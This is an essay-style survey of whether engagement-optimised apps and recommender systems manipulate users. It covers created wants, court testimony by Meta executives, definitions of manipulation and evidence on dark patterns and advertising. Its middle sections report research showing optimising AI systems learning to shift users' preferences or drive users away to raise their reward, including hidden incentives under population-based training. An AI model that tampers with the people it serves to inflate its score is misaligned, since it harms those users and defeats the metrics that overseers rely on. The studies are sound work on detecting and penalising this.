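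Dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. Zuckerberg testified that people who don't feel safe in one online community eventually join another. The printer example showed why a rival may gain nothing by exposing a hidden cost, but a rival can still win over people who have noticed the problem themselves.

Users can also make rules, such as leaving the phone outside the bedroom, and use whatever controls a company provides. In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, who then ran Facebook's public affairs, objected to critics who portray users as "powerless victims" and said that companies needed to give users more control. Facebook then let users switch to a feed that showed the newest posts first, according to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*. A reply in Tech Policy Press called Clegg's view "the myth of the empowered user" and questioned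 the assumption that users make informed, rational decisions.

A control can also come too late to protect someone. Testifying at a separate trial in New Mexico, Mosseri acknowledged that Meta's platforms could make unwanted recommendations. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a woman who saw content about babies after a miscarriage. Mosseri cited Instagram's tool for resetting recommendations as a solution. The tool could spare the woman more such posts, but only if she knew about it, and only after the first ones had upset her.

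### Harms that customers don't notice

Hayek's literature example shows that a want can be valuable even though someone else created it, but not that every way of creating a want is acceptable. His argument is only about where wants come from, so it doesn't distinguish a teacher who gets a pupil to love novels by reading good ones aloud from a company that makes a customer crave cigarettes. A good result doesn't excuse the method either. *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (Crisp, 1987) rejected the economist Phillip Nelson's conclusion that persuasive advertising serves consumers' interests even if it overrides their autonomy.

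Customers can protect themselves better when they can see the problem. They can taste that a soup is bad and find a hotel's parking fee on the bill, but a viewer who loses twenty minutes a night to autoplay may never add up the time. Reviewers can't help much when a product is personalised, because the feed they test differs from the ones their readers get.

Repeat use is a particularly weak sign of satisfaction when the product forms a habit. Mosseri disputed the word "addiction" in court but acknowledged "problematic use", according to Good Morning America. Once a company admits that some people use its product in a way that is bad for them, it can't treat their return as proof that they're content. Kaley's lawyer presented Zuckerberg with a 2020 document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, but few people would conclude that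 Facebook served them four times as well. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube to blame for Kaley's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

Even customers who are sincerely content may be judging a product by a taste it gave them, which was Galbraith's worry about created wants.

### Who else should judge?

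Customers sometimes misjudge what is good for them, but critics and regulators don't necessarily judge better. Hayek suspected that Galbraith's argument served to justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. Zuckerberg raised a similar objection to removing Instagram's beauty filters. Experts hired by Meta had affirmed that the filters contributed to body-image problems among young girls, but he thought removing them would be "paternalistic". Meta kept the filters but didn't recommend them.

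An experiment gives this complaint some support. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let participants decide which options someone else could choose from, where each option was a set of payments on different dates. Participants often removed the options an impatient person would pick, although they could have offered advice instead, and they believed they were helping. They acted as if they wanted others to live up to their own ideals, rather than to protect others from temptations they struggled with themselves. Those who intervened in the experiment were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies. We can't tell from this whether the people they restricted would have thanked them, but it is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one knows what others really want.

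The complaint is stronger against bans than against rules that make a choice easier to see. Moving the autoplay switch back to the front of the menu takes nothing from a viewer who likes autoplay. If Meta turned autoplay off by default, as the European Commission wants, that viewer would need a moment to turn it back on. The complaint is also weaker when the users are children, and Kaley says she began using social media at six.

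A company that sets a default is deciding for other people, just as a regulator would be, and unlike a regulator it may earn more if they stay longer. But a company that badly misjudges its customers will lose some of them, as Coca-Cola feared in 1985, while a regulator that turns off a feature people enjoyed may never find out.

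## The view that software tuned to engagement manipulates without anyone intending it

Someone at the video app decided where to put the autoplay switch, but software picks the next video for each viewer. The company only sets what the software should maximise, such as minutes watched. People who hold the third view expect the software to change its viewers if doing so makes them watch more. This could happen even at a company with no rivals, and its staff might never find out.

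### Russell's argument

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that software designed to maximise clicks does better "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so even software with no political aim would push people towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

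Four years later, Russell (2023) put it more cautiously to US senators in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He said that theory and simulations suggest that recommenders manipulate people into being predictable, and he relied on common sense to link being predictable with being extreme. That link is the weakest step, because someone who watches only chess is very predictable without being extreme. The same software could just as well narrow people's tastes.

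The general argument doesn't depend on predictability, though. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and that a strong taste can produce more engagement than a mild one. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) described people who found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories were extremely good at getting clicks, and argued that a fairly simple algorithm with the same goal could find the same trick.

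### A ten-day example

The argument needs two relationships. How long someone watches today depends on the item shown and on what the person currently prefers. What the person prefers tomorrow depends on the same two things. If *a* is the item, *θ* the preference and *r* the minutes watched, then on day *t*:

- *r*ₜ = *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)
- *θ*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

The software chooses items to make the total of *r* as large as possible over some number of days, called its horizon.

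Suppose showing a viewer calm videos gets 10 minutes of viewing a day. Showing outrage videos gets only 8 minutes on the first day, but the viewer acquires a taste for them, so viewing time rises by a minute a day until it reaches 14.

| Horizon in days | Calm, total minutes | Outrage, total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 119 |

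Software that optimizes over one day selects calm, but lengthening the horizon to ten days makes it select outrage, by 119 minutes to 100. Nobody chose to change the viewer. The engineer who lengthened the horizon may only have wanted the app to stop annoying people to get one more click.

The software doesn't need a concept of a preference, either. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Software that records only clicks can't tell them apart, but it can still learn that viewing goes up after an early run of outrage. In their simulation of political content, a standard learning algorithm consistently polarised users with its first recommendations, and later recommendations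 that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably.

If we replace outrage with jazz, the numbers work equally well, but most people would be glad for the viewer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, likewise point out that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable. We can use the mathematics to work out when changing someone increases the system's reward, but not whether the change is bad. Whether an unintended change counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

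The incentive disappears if either relationship is removed. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes removing the link between the changed user and the score by rewarding the software for the clicks that the original user would have made. The original viewer in the example watches outrage for 8 minutes every day, so outrage scores 80 over ten days, which is less than calm scores. But it is hard to predict what the original viewer would have done when most of the company's data may come from a viewer it has already changed.

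### Hidden incentives

Engineers might instead try to stop the software from learning that changing users raises its score, for example by scoring it only on the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this can fail in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there, and they showed that a new training method can lead the system to act on it even though the goal stays the same.

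In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round, but the researchers set the program to count only the current round. It should therefore never have cooperated, and with basic training it almost never did. Then the researchers added an outer loop, in which they trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The programs now often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate had higher scores by the time they were compared, so they survived, even though each program still counted only the current round. Outrage follows the same pattern, since it loses two minutes on the first day and gains them back later.

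The researchers also simulated a news site. Readers grew more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and they came back less often if it didn't interest them. With the outer loop, the recommender got better at predicting clicks, but readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. So a recommender can get a more predictable audience by driving some people away, without changing anyone's mind. Someone who studied only the remaining users could mistake this for the effect Russell describes.

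Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so it can't show that real readers have them. In the simulation, the outer loop produced extra change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. If real systems behave similarly, a company whose predictions improve as it gathers data could drift into changing its users without changing its goal.

### Carroll's simulations and the penalty

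The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which Russell co-wrote, compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. The long-term recommender used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each simulated user had a preference that could point in any direction around a circle. The researchers made users choose less randomly in two parts of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The long-term recommender moved users far from their starting preferences and gathered them in one place. The short-term recommender did the same, but much less.

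To judge these changes, the researchers asked how much the same items would have appealed to two imaginary versions of each user, one who kept the original preferences and one who developed new ones while seeing random items. The proposed penalty adds both scores to the recommender's goal, with the same weight as engagement, so that items only the changed user would like count for less.

| Whose preferences judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
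|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement from items that were worth nothing by its users' original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would not consider slight. Compared with the short-horizon recommender, the loss was only about 8%.

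They suggested that companies could run such checks before releasing a recommender. A company would train a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then use it to simulate how the new recommender would change those users. In the experiment, a penalised recommender trained with such a model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the simulated users.

Russell cited this paper when he told senators that recommenders manipulate people, but it supports a weaker claim. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice, and that they had deliberately chosen a setting where manipulation would be advantageous.

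Later work found problems with the penalty. It treats the preferences people would have developed without the recommender as a safe standard. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that this means giving up on helping anyone develop better ones, as a tutor or therapist might. A recommender subject to the penalty can also still push people into things they will regret. In an example the 2024 paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Software that serves the ambition will push him into that life.

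Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for software that can change its users. Each goal either risked rewarding influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. The most permissive goal was to satisfy the preferences people end up with, because it lets people judge the software after it has changed them. They argue that the standard way of training language models on people's ratings comes close to this goal. Kanwal and Tran have since proposed that designers should aim to govern how preferences change and ask whether people endorse the changes on reflection. That resembles an endorsement test, but it is a proposal about what the goal should be, not evidence of what today's recommenders do to their users.

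### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Software can also serve people badly when their wants never change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that sincerely tries to benefit its users but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

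Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self benefits from the first few items, but after that it would rather spend the time elsewhere.

Let *v* be the value of an item to the considered self and *W* the value of spending that time on something else. After each item, *q* is the chance that the considered self still wants more, and *p* is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. For someone who uses the product, the averages per visit are:

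- items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the items the considered self wanted and the second covers the overrun. In an invented example with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item brings a loss of 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
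| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard as users will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that counts only items watched can't distinguish the last two rows. Both double its engagement, but one doubles the benefit to users and the other reduces it to zero.

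If the company keeps making its content harder to stop watching, engagement rises until the benefit to the user reaches zero. Past that point the considered self sees that a visit isn't worth it and stops opening the app, so engagement suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if a company changes its content only in this way, the version with the most engagement gives users no benefit. When content that is harder to stop watching is also more valuable, engagement and benefit may rise together for a while before benefit starts to fall. So the same autoplay feature could be good for people watching one kind of video and bad for people watching another.

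The model assumes that the considered self predicts the overrun correctly. A viewer who underestimates it, like the naive printer buyer who forgets the cost of ink, would keep coming back despite being worse off for it.

### The objection from short horizons

In the ten-day example, software that looked only one day ahead left the viewer alone, and many real recommenders may be similarly short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally aimed at people's current wants, but that companies were increasingly optimising for long-term engagement. Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, according to a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question, but the person replying couldn't tell whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well.

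The person who asked the question accepted that sophisticated enough software would change people's preferences, but doubted that any did so yet. Making someone more predictable is hard, and the gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Software might also make someone more predictable without necessarily changing what they want, for example by introducing them to a new channel and then correctly predicting that they will click on the next episode.

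A lot of outrage in people's feeds wouldn't answer this objection, because feeds could become angrier without any software having learned to change its users. If outrage kept people on the app for 11 minutes on the first day instead of 8, software designed to maximize only that day's use would pick it too. People who post also adapt to what gets noticed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

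Russell told senators that social media companies were too secretive for anyone to run large-scale experiments testing his claim. That secrecy may explain why there is little direct evidence, but it is no reason to assume that the missing evidence would support him.

A short horizon doesn't fully protect users. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models software that assumes people's tastes are fixed while its recommendations are changing them. In the ten-day example, suppose the viewer watches outrage for three days during an election. On the fourth day outrage would earn 11 minutes against 10 for calm, so even software with a one-day horizon would keep showing it. Short horizons also favor clickbait, which wins a click today but reduces the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But in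 all these cases the software goes after today's clicks, and any lasting change in the user is a side effect. Russell claims that software gives up clicks today to have a more profitable user later.

### Whether A/B tests supply the long horizon

Someone who holds the third view can reply that the company considers longer-term effects than those its software is tuned for. Companies run A/B tests on retention (whether people keep coming back), and these tests can last for weeks.

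Suppose the video app's recommenders all look one day ahead, but one version shows more outrage because of a quirk in how it weighs comments. It would lose a three-day test by 27 minutes to 30 but win a two-week test by 175 to 140, so a company running the longer test would keep it and start testing variations on it. The repeated tests work like the outer loop in Krueger's experiments, with managers doing the selecting. If each user stays with one version throughout, the version that changes a user also gets credit for the extra viewing. Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this in their simple tests by moving the programs around, so that the next program got the benefits of each one's changes, but this didn't work well on their simulated news site.

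So far this is only an analogy. On the simulated news site, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and automatically replaced the ones that did worse. A company might compare a handful of versions over several weeks, and its managers may care about things besides retention. The tiny gain from Netflix's improvements to its recommender suggests that the effects may also be too small to notice.

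Long tests might even protect users. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, modelled a company whose most profitable content may not be what its users like best. Users' satisfaction rises or falls over their visits, and dissatisfied users come back less often. If people who drift away are harder to win back, the company may do best by offering more satisfying content, and people may use the product more. A company running a retention test would then reject outrage if the outrage made enough viewers quit within the two weeks. In Kleinberg's model, though, people keep visiting until the benefit has gone, so the company would see retention fall only very late.

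To support the reply, we would need company records showing which measures, over how many weeks, decided which versions survived. We would also need to know whether the winning versions changed what people want. A company could find out by giving everyone the same feed after a test ended. If people from the winning group still chose more outrage months later, the winning version had probably changed their preferences rather than just served the old ones better. The change in preferences would also have to explain why the version won. A lead that appeared only after several days, mainly among people whose tastes had changed, would suggest that it did, while a lead from the first day would suggest that the version was just better at getting clicks. To support Russell's narrower claim, we would also need to measure whether the same prediction method, left unchanged, predicts these people's clicks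 more accurately than before the test.

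## Where shaping a taste ends and manipulation begins

People who hold the three views disagree partly because they mean different things by manipulation. Hanson and Kysar counted any use of customers' predictable errors as manipulation, even when it led people to buy soup they enjoyed. Someone who defends creating wants can reserve the word for lies and tricks, and will then find much less manipulation. Russell says that software manipulates people, which makes sense only if manipulation doesn't require a wish to mislead.

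Four cases help to compare the definitions:

- A shop demonstrates a new phone, and people who were content with their old phones now want it.
- An app shows a feed that never ends, and software picks each item to keep people there.
- A company lets people subscribe with one click but makes them telephone to cancel.
- An adviser recommends a product as if neutral, although its seller is paying for the recommendation.

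### Whether the influence has to be hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. A persuader gives reasons openly. A coercer leaves only one acceptable option, but the victim knows what is going on. A manipulator steers people without their noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Susser and colleagues argue that once people notice an influence, they can weigh it like any other factor and regain control of the decision.

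In one of their examples of temptation without manipulation, friends parade martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In another example, friends secretly plan to stop the person drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol, and it works. On their account this is manipulation, even though the person ends up doing what he or she thinks best.

Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden, in the sense that matters for manipulation, when it defeats the usually reliable assumptions people make about what influences them. A stricter test would count almost any influence as hidden, because nobody knows everything that influences them. Smokers can guess why cigarette packs carry frightening pictures. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put them there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, that guess would be wrong and the same pictures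 would be manipulative. Paid advice that looks neutral is manipulative for the same reason.

The feed is harder to classify. Anyone can see that it doesn't end, but few people know why a particular item appears when it does. In 2017 an Australian newspaper described a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt anxious or like failures. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues thought the practice would be manipulative "beyond any doubt" if it happened.

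Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also be open. In one example, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse and so lose a promotion. In another, a marketing expert nearing 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues argue that in cases like the first, the temptation is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the person gave in to a bad reason. That seems strained, because if an app keeps someone scrolling past midnight, few people would say it had either coerced or persuaded them.

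Klenk also points out that if manipulation must stay hidden to count, a car salesman is no longer a manipulator once the buyer sees through his tricks. Governments might then prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over restraining the companies that use them. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. The salesman's pitch can be a manipulative practice even when it fails.

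### What the company believes and what it cares about

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to lying. He holds that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone manipulates another person by trying to move one of these away from its ideal, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous with evidence Iago knows is worthless. Describing starving children vividly to make someone care more isn't manipulation if the speaker thinks the children deserve that much care.

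On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer accepts for the other person. Someone who repeats a falsehood they believe isn't lying, and Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser likewise isn't manipulating anyone, though the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. So the video app's designers are manipulating viewers if they privately think the viewers should go to bed, but not if they honestly believe an unbroken feed is good for viewers. A company could therefore stop manipulating its users by coming to believe its own publicity, without changing the feed.

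The philosopher Anne Barnhill asks instead whether the influence typically goes against the person's interests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). That closes the loophole, but someone then has to say what those interests are.

For Klenk, manipulation depends on what the influencer cares about. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they may have. On this account, the phone demonstration isn't manipulative if the shop chose it because it shows what the phone can do. A meditation app's notification is manipulative if the company would have sent it anyway to raise engagement, even if it also reminds someone of a good reason to meditate.

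The team that buried the video app's switch was manipulating viewers if it moved the switch to protect its viewing figures. If it only wanted a tidier menu, it wasn't manipulating them, because it wasn't trying to get them to do anything.

Klenk admits that very many ordinary sales count as manipulative by this definition. He can accept that because he doesn't think manipulation is always bad, and he suspects that parents of young children often manipulate them permissibly. But if manipulation isn't always bad, calling a company manipulative is a much weaker accusation.

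### Exploiting people's weaknesses

Bhargava and Velasquez's *Ethics of the Attention Economy* argues that companies wrong people by addicting them to social media, whether or not we call it manipulation, which the paper doesn't define. Addiction harms people, and companies could provide the benefits of social media without addictive features such as infinite scroll, which removes the end of the page, where someone might have stopped.

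Bhargava and Velasquez also think the way the feed works is insulting to users. Unlike a cigarette, the feed adapts to each person. It learns from their behaviour what will keep them using it, so users supply the data that makes it more addictive to them. Bhargava and Velasquez think that using people against themselves in this way treats their interests as if they didn't matter.

Their last argument is about exploitation, or taking advantage of someone's weakness for your own ends. This isn't always wrong. For example, a basketball player may exploit a defender's lapse of attention. They think exploitation is wrong when it is also disrespectful, as when a company profits from a craving it helped to create. Former addicts can hardly avoid the internet the way they can avoid casinos.

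Bhargava and Velasquez take no position on whether companies intend the harm, so their argument could apply to a design that software found by trial and error. But it doesn't cover people who use a feed heavily without being addicted. Excluding surveys that simply asked people whether they felt addicted, the studies Bhargava and Velasquez cite found rates of social media addiction ranging from 8.6% in a sample of young Peruvians to 36.9% among users in a sample of Indian students. The argument therefore doesn't apply to most users in those studies.

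Unlike companies funded by advertising, subscription services don't need customers to keep watching as long as they keep paying. A subscription removes one reason to make a product addictive, but it also makes customers who have stopped watching especially profitable, which gives the company a reason to make cancelling difficult.

### Reflection and endorsement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In a 2016 definition that Susser and colleagues quote, he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. This definition fits the feed well because the feed removes a pause in which someone might have reflected.

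The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition of manipulation causes difficulty. Sunstein thinks it could be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save a victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if so, the kidnapper presumably got as much chance to reflect as the situation called for, and by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated him. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong and doubts that one definition can cover everything. His test cases include a feed tuned to engagement and a hotel that leaves compulsory fees out of its advertised price.

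Under the endorsement test, people judge for themselves once they know what influenced them. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues also quote, has a similar standard. He says manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse" if they thought about it clearly. Wood's standard applies to the method, while the endorsement test applies to the result. Someone who read the calorie articles might be glad they didn't drink but still resent the friends' plan.

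These authors discuss only some of the four cases, so most of the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. Each entry is a verdict on whether the case is manipulation or, in the exploitation row, whether it wrongs people.

| Account | Phone demonstration | Endless feed | Hard-to-cancel subscription | Paid advice as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only the parts the company hides | Only if it hides the difficulty at sign-up | Yes |
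| Pushing people away from ideals | No, if the shop is sincere | Yes, if designers think people should stop | Yes, if it relies on confusion or guilt | Yes, if the adviser thinks the payment is relevant |
| Indifference to reasons | No, if the shop means to inform | Yes, if engagement alone decides | Yes | Yes, if payment alone decides |
| Exploitation | No | Yes, for people it addicts | Probably | Probably |
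| Too little reflection | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Probably | Yes |
| Endorsement test | Usually no | Depends on the user | Usually yes | Depends on the buyer |

The accounts mostly agree about the demonstration and the paid advice. The subscription is harder to classify because customers waiting on the phone know what the company is doing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging and peer pressure are equally open, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Noggle's more recent theory, from 2025, covers such pressure when it makes people act against their own better judgment, as when a customer gives up and keeps paying.

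The verdicts on the feed differ most, and the drift claim depends heavily on products like it.

### What each definition does to the drift claim

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software that keeps whatever raises engagement could plausibly come to influence people in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires intent, most optimisation of this kind isn't manipulation, and the third view is wrong whatever the software does to people. The claim that companies drift into manipulation would then be about what managers intend, and testing it would require internal documents. A company could even reduce how much of its influence counts as manipulation by leaving more decisions to software and not looking at how the software gets its results.

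Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation doesn't require full intent. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how you get it. Others say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense of the word.

Defining manipulation by indifference, as Klenk does, has the opposite problem. A company that chooses features by engagement alone doesn't care whether those features show people reasons, so nearly everything it does to keep its users counts as manipulative. The claim that such companies manipulate is then true by definition, and no experiment on users could refute it. The definition also leaves little room for drift, because almost all of a company's influence is manipulative from the day it adopts engagement as its goal, and that share can't rise much as the company grows.

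The share could still rise at a company that first relied on its founder's taste and later made decisions using A/B tests. That would be a real change, but we couldn't tell from it whether users were worse off.

If we instead defined manipulation as wrongful influence, we would have to settle the moral argument before counting any cases. The endorsement test avoids these problems because its result depends on what people say, and they could say yes or no.

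### When the influence also produces the endorsement

The hardest objection to the endorsement test is that a company that changes what people want may also change what they approve of, so companies that are better at shaping people will do better on the test. If the video app turns someone who liked calm videos into someone who loves outrage, that person may well be glad of the change.

The philosopher Jon Elster described a related problem in the 1980s. He called wants that adjust to what is available "adaptive preferences" and illustrated them with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox sincerely says he doesn't want the grapes, but that is a poor reason for keeping them out of his reach. The app's viewer differs from the fox in that a company arranged the viewer's circumstances and earns money from the result. In both cases, though, the circumstances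 we want to evaluate have influenced what the fox or the viewer thinks of them.

One reply is that people don't automatically come to approve of a feature they use. Most people in the Netflix experiment disliked autoplay even though they all had it on. When people reject a feature after having it for years, that is strong evidence, because the company has had every chance to win them over. Their approval is weaker evidence for the same reason.

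A second reply is to ask about the method, as Wood does. Someone who has come to love the feed can still object to the buried switch. This helps unless people have seen so many buried switches that they consider them normal.

We could also ask people the company hasn't influenced, such as a randomly chosen group who never had the feature. But someone who has never listened to jazz can't easily judge whether it would be good to love it, so these people might reject changes they would later be grateful for.

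It may be better to ask the same people again after some time without the product. Elster suggested that a preference that merely adapted to circumstances tends to reverse when they change, while one that comes from learning tends to last. This test isn't conclusive, because a craving can also last.

None of these replies provides a judge free of all influence. Hayek's argument about learned wants implies that requiring one would also count against a love of novels. Researchers can still check whether people's answers depend on when they are asked. If people approve of a method before they encounter it, while they use the product and after a long break from it, the product probably isn't the reason they approve. We should be suspicious if they approve only while using it.

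### A definition that researchers could test

To test the drift claim, we could call a company's influence on a person manipulative when two things are true:

1. The influence would have much less effect if the company explained it plainly and made it easy to refuse.
2. The person rejects the method after learning how it works and spending some time without it.

Researchers could check the first condition by comparing randomly chosen groups, and the second by asking people. The first condition excludes honest persuasion that people resent. A documentary that puts someone off meat would probably work just as well if the filmmakers explained what they were trying to do. The second excludes conveniences that people are glad to have, such as autoplay for some viewers. Neither condition involves intent or engagement, so the definition doesn't settle in advance which companies manipulate.

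Suppose an app gives a million people a lasting new taste in its first year, and both conditions hold for 200,000 of them. Five years later it does this to ten million people a year, and both conditions hold for four million. The manipulative share has risen from 20% to 40%, which is drift. If both conditions held for only two million, the app would be manipulating ten times as many people as in its first year, but there would be no drift because the share would still be 20%. Researchers would have to count the hard-to-cancel subscription separately, because it makes leaving difficult without changing what people want.

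This definition excludes failed attempts, which Noggle would count as manipulation. It doesn't distinguish a manager who hides a switch on purpose from software that finds the trick by accident, so it is little help in assigning blame. It also excludes open temptation that still works after a full explanation, like the drinks offered to the recovering alcoholic. Young children may not be able to give the informed answer that the second condition requires.

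It also misses people whom a company has won over so completely that they approve of its methods even after a long break. If companies get better at winning such approval as they grow, the measured share of manipulation could fall while the problem that worries critics gets worse.

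## How far companies can change what people want

The proposed test for manipulation applies only where a company has changed what people want, and arguments and simulations can't show how often that happens. Experiments on real people show that companies can easily change individual choices, and that heavy use of some products leaves people with a habit. There is much less evidence on whether companies can change tastes and values, although the claim that they drift into manipulation is mainly about those.

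### Single choices

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they did not intend, or would not make if the options were clear. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work by offering nearly 2,000 American adults a data protection and identity theft plan, which the participants believed was real. One group could accept or decline. A second saw mild dark patterns, such as a button marked as recommended and a request to give a reason for declining. A third also had to sit through screens of information before declining. According to slides Strahilevitz presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), 11% of the first group accepted, 26% of the second and 42% of the third.

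Counting participants who quit partway through as refusals lowers the last figure to 37%, which implies that about one in eight people facing the aggressive version quit. A real company might lose those customers, but it would still sign up more than three times as many people as with a plain offer. The results cover one decision on one day and, like those for the pre-ticked insurance, are not evidence of any change in lasting wants.

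Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie requests they saw while browsing. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the request contained no dark pattern. The most effective dark pattern was hiding the other options behind one more click, much as the video app buried its switch. Purely visual changes had less effect. Larger and better-known companies got somewhat more consent than others.

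Advertising was Galbraith's main worry, but in the largest studies its typical effect is small. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods in the United States. They couldn't assign advertisements at random, so they relied on quirks in how stations sell airtime. Companies buy most slots in bulk and well in advance, so how much a brand advertises in a given area and week depends partly on which slots happened to be available or cheap. For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%, counting purchases up to a year later. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

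Earlier reviews of published research estimated an average effect of more than 1.5% for the same increase, perhaps partly because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Shapiro and colleagues also calculated that, for over 80% of the brands, a given week's advertising cost more than it earned. Managers may keep spending because they overestimate what advertising does, or because they fear that admitting it does little would hurt their careers. But many of these brands were already familiar, and their buyers had seen advertisements for years. We can't learn from small changes in Coca-Cola's advertising how much advertising did to make people want soft drinks in the first place.

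Online advertisers can target individuals, but the typical Facebook campaign studied in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) led few extra people to buy or register. The paper analysed 663 experiments, each of which withheld a campaign's advertisements from a random group of users. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.4 million people. The median increase was 29% for page views and similar early steps, but 5% for purchases, registrations and other final steps. For these final steps, the median campaign produced about two extra actions per 10,000 people who saw it. A few campaigns did far better, which raised the average increase across all outcomes to 52%, against a median of 9%.

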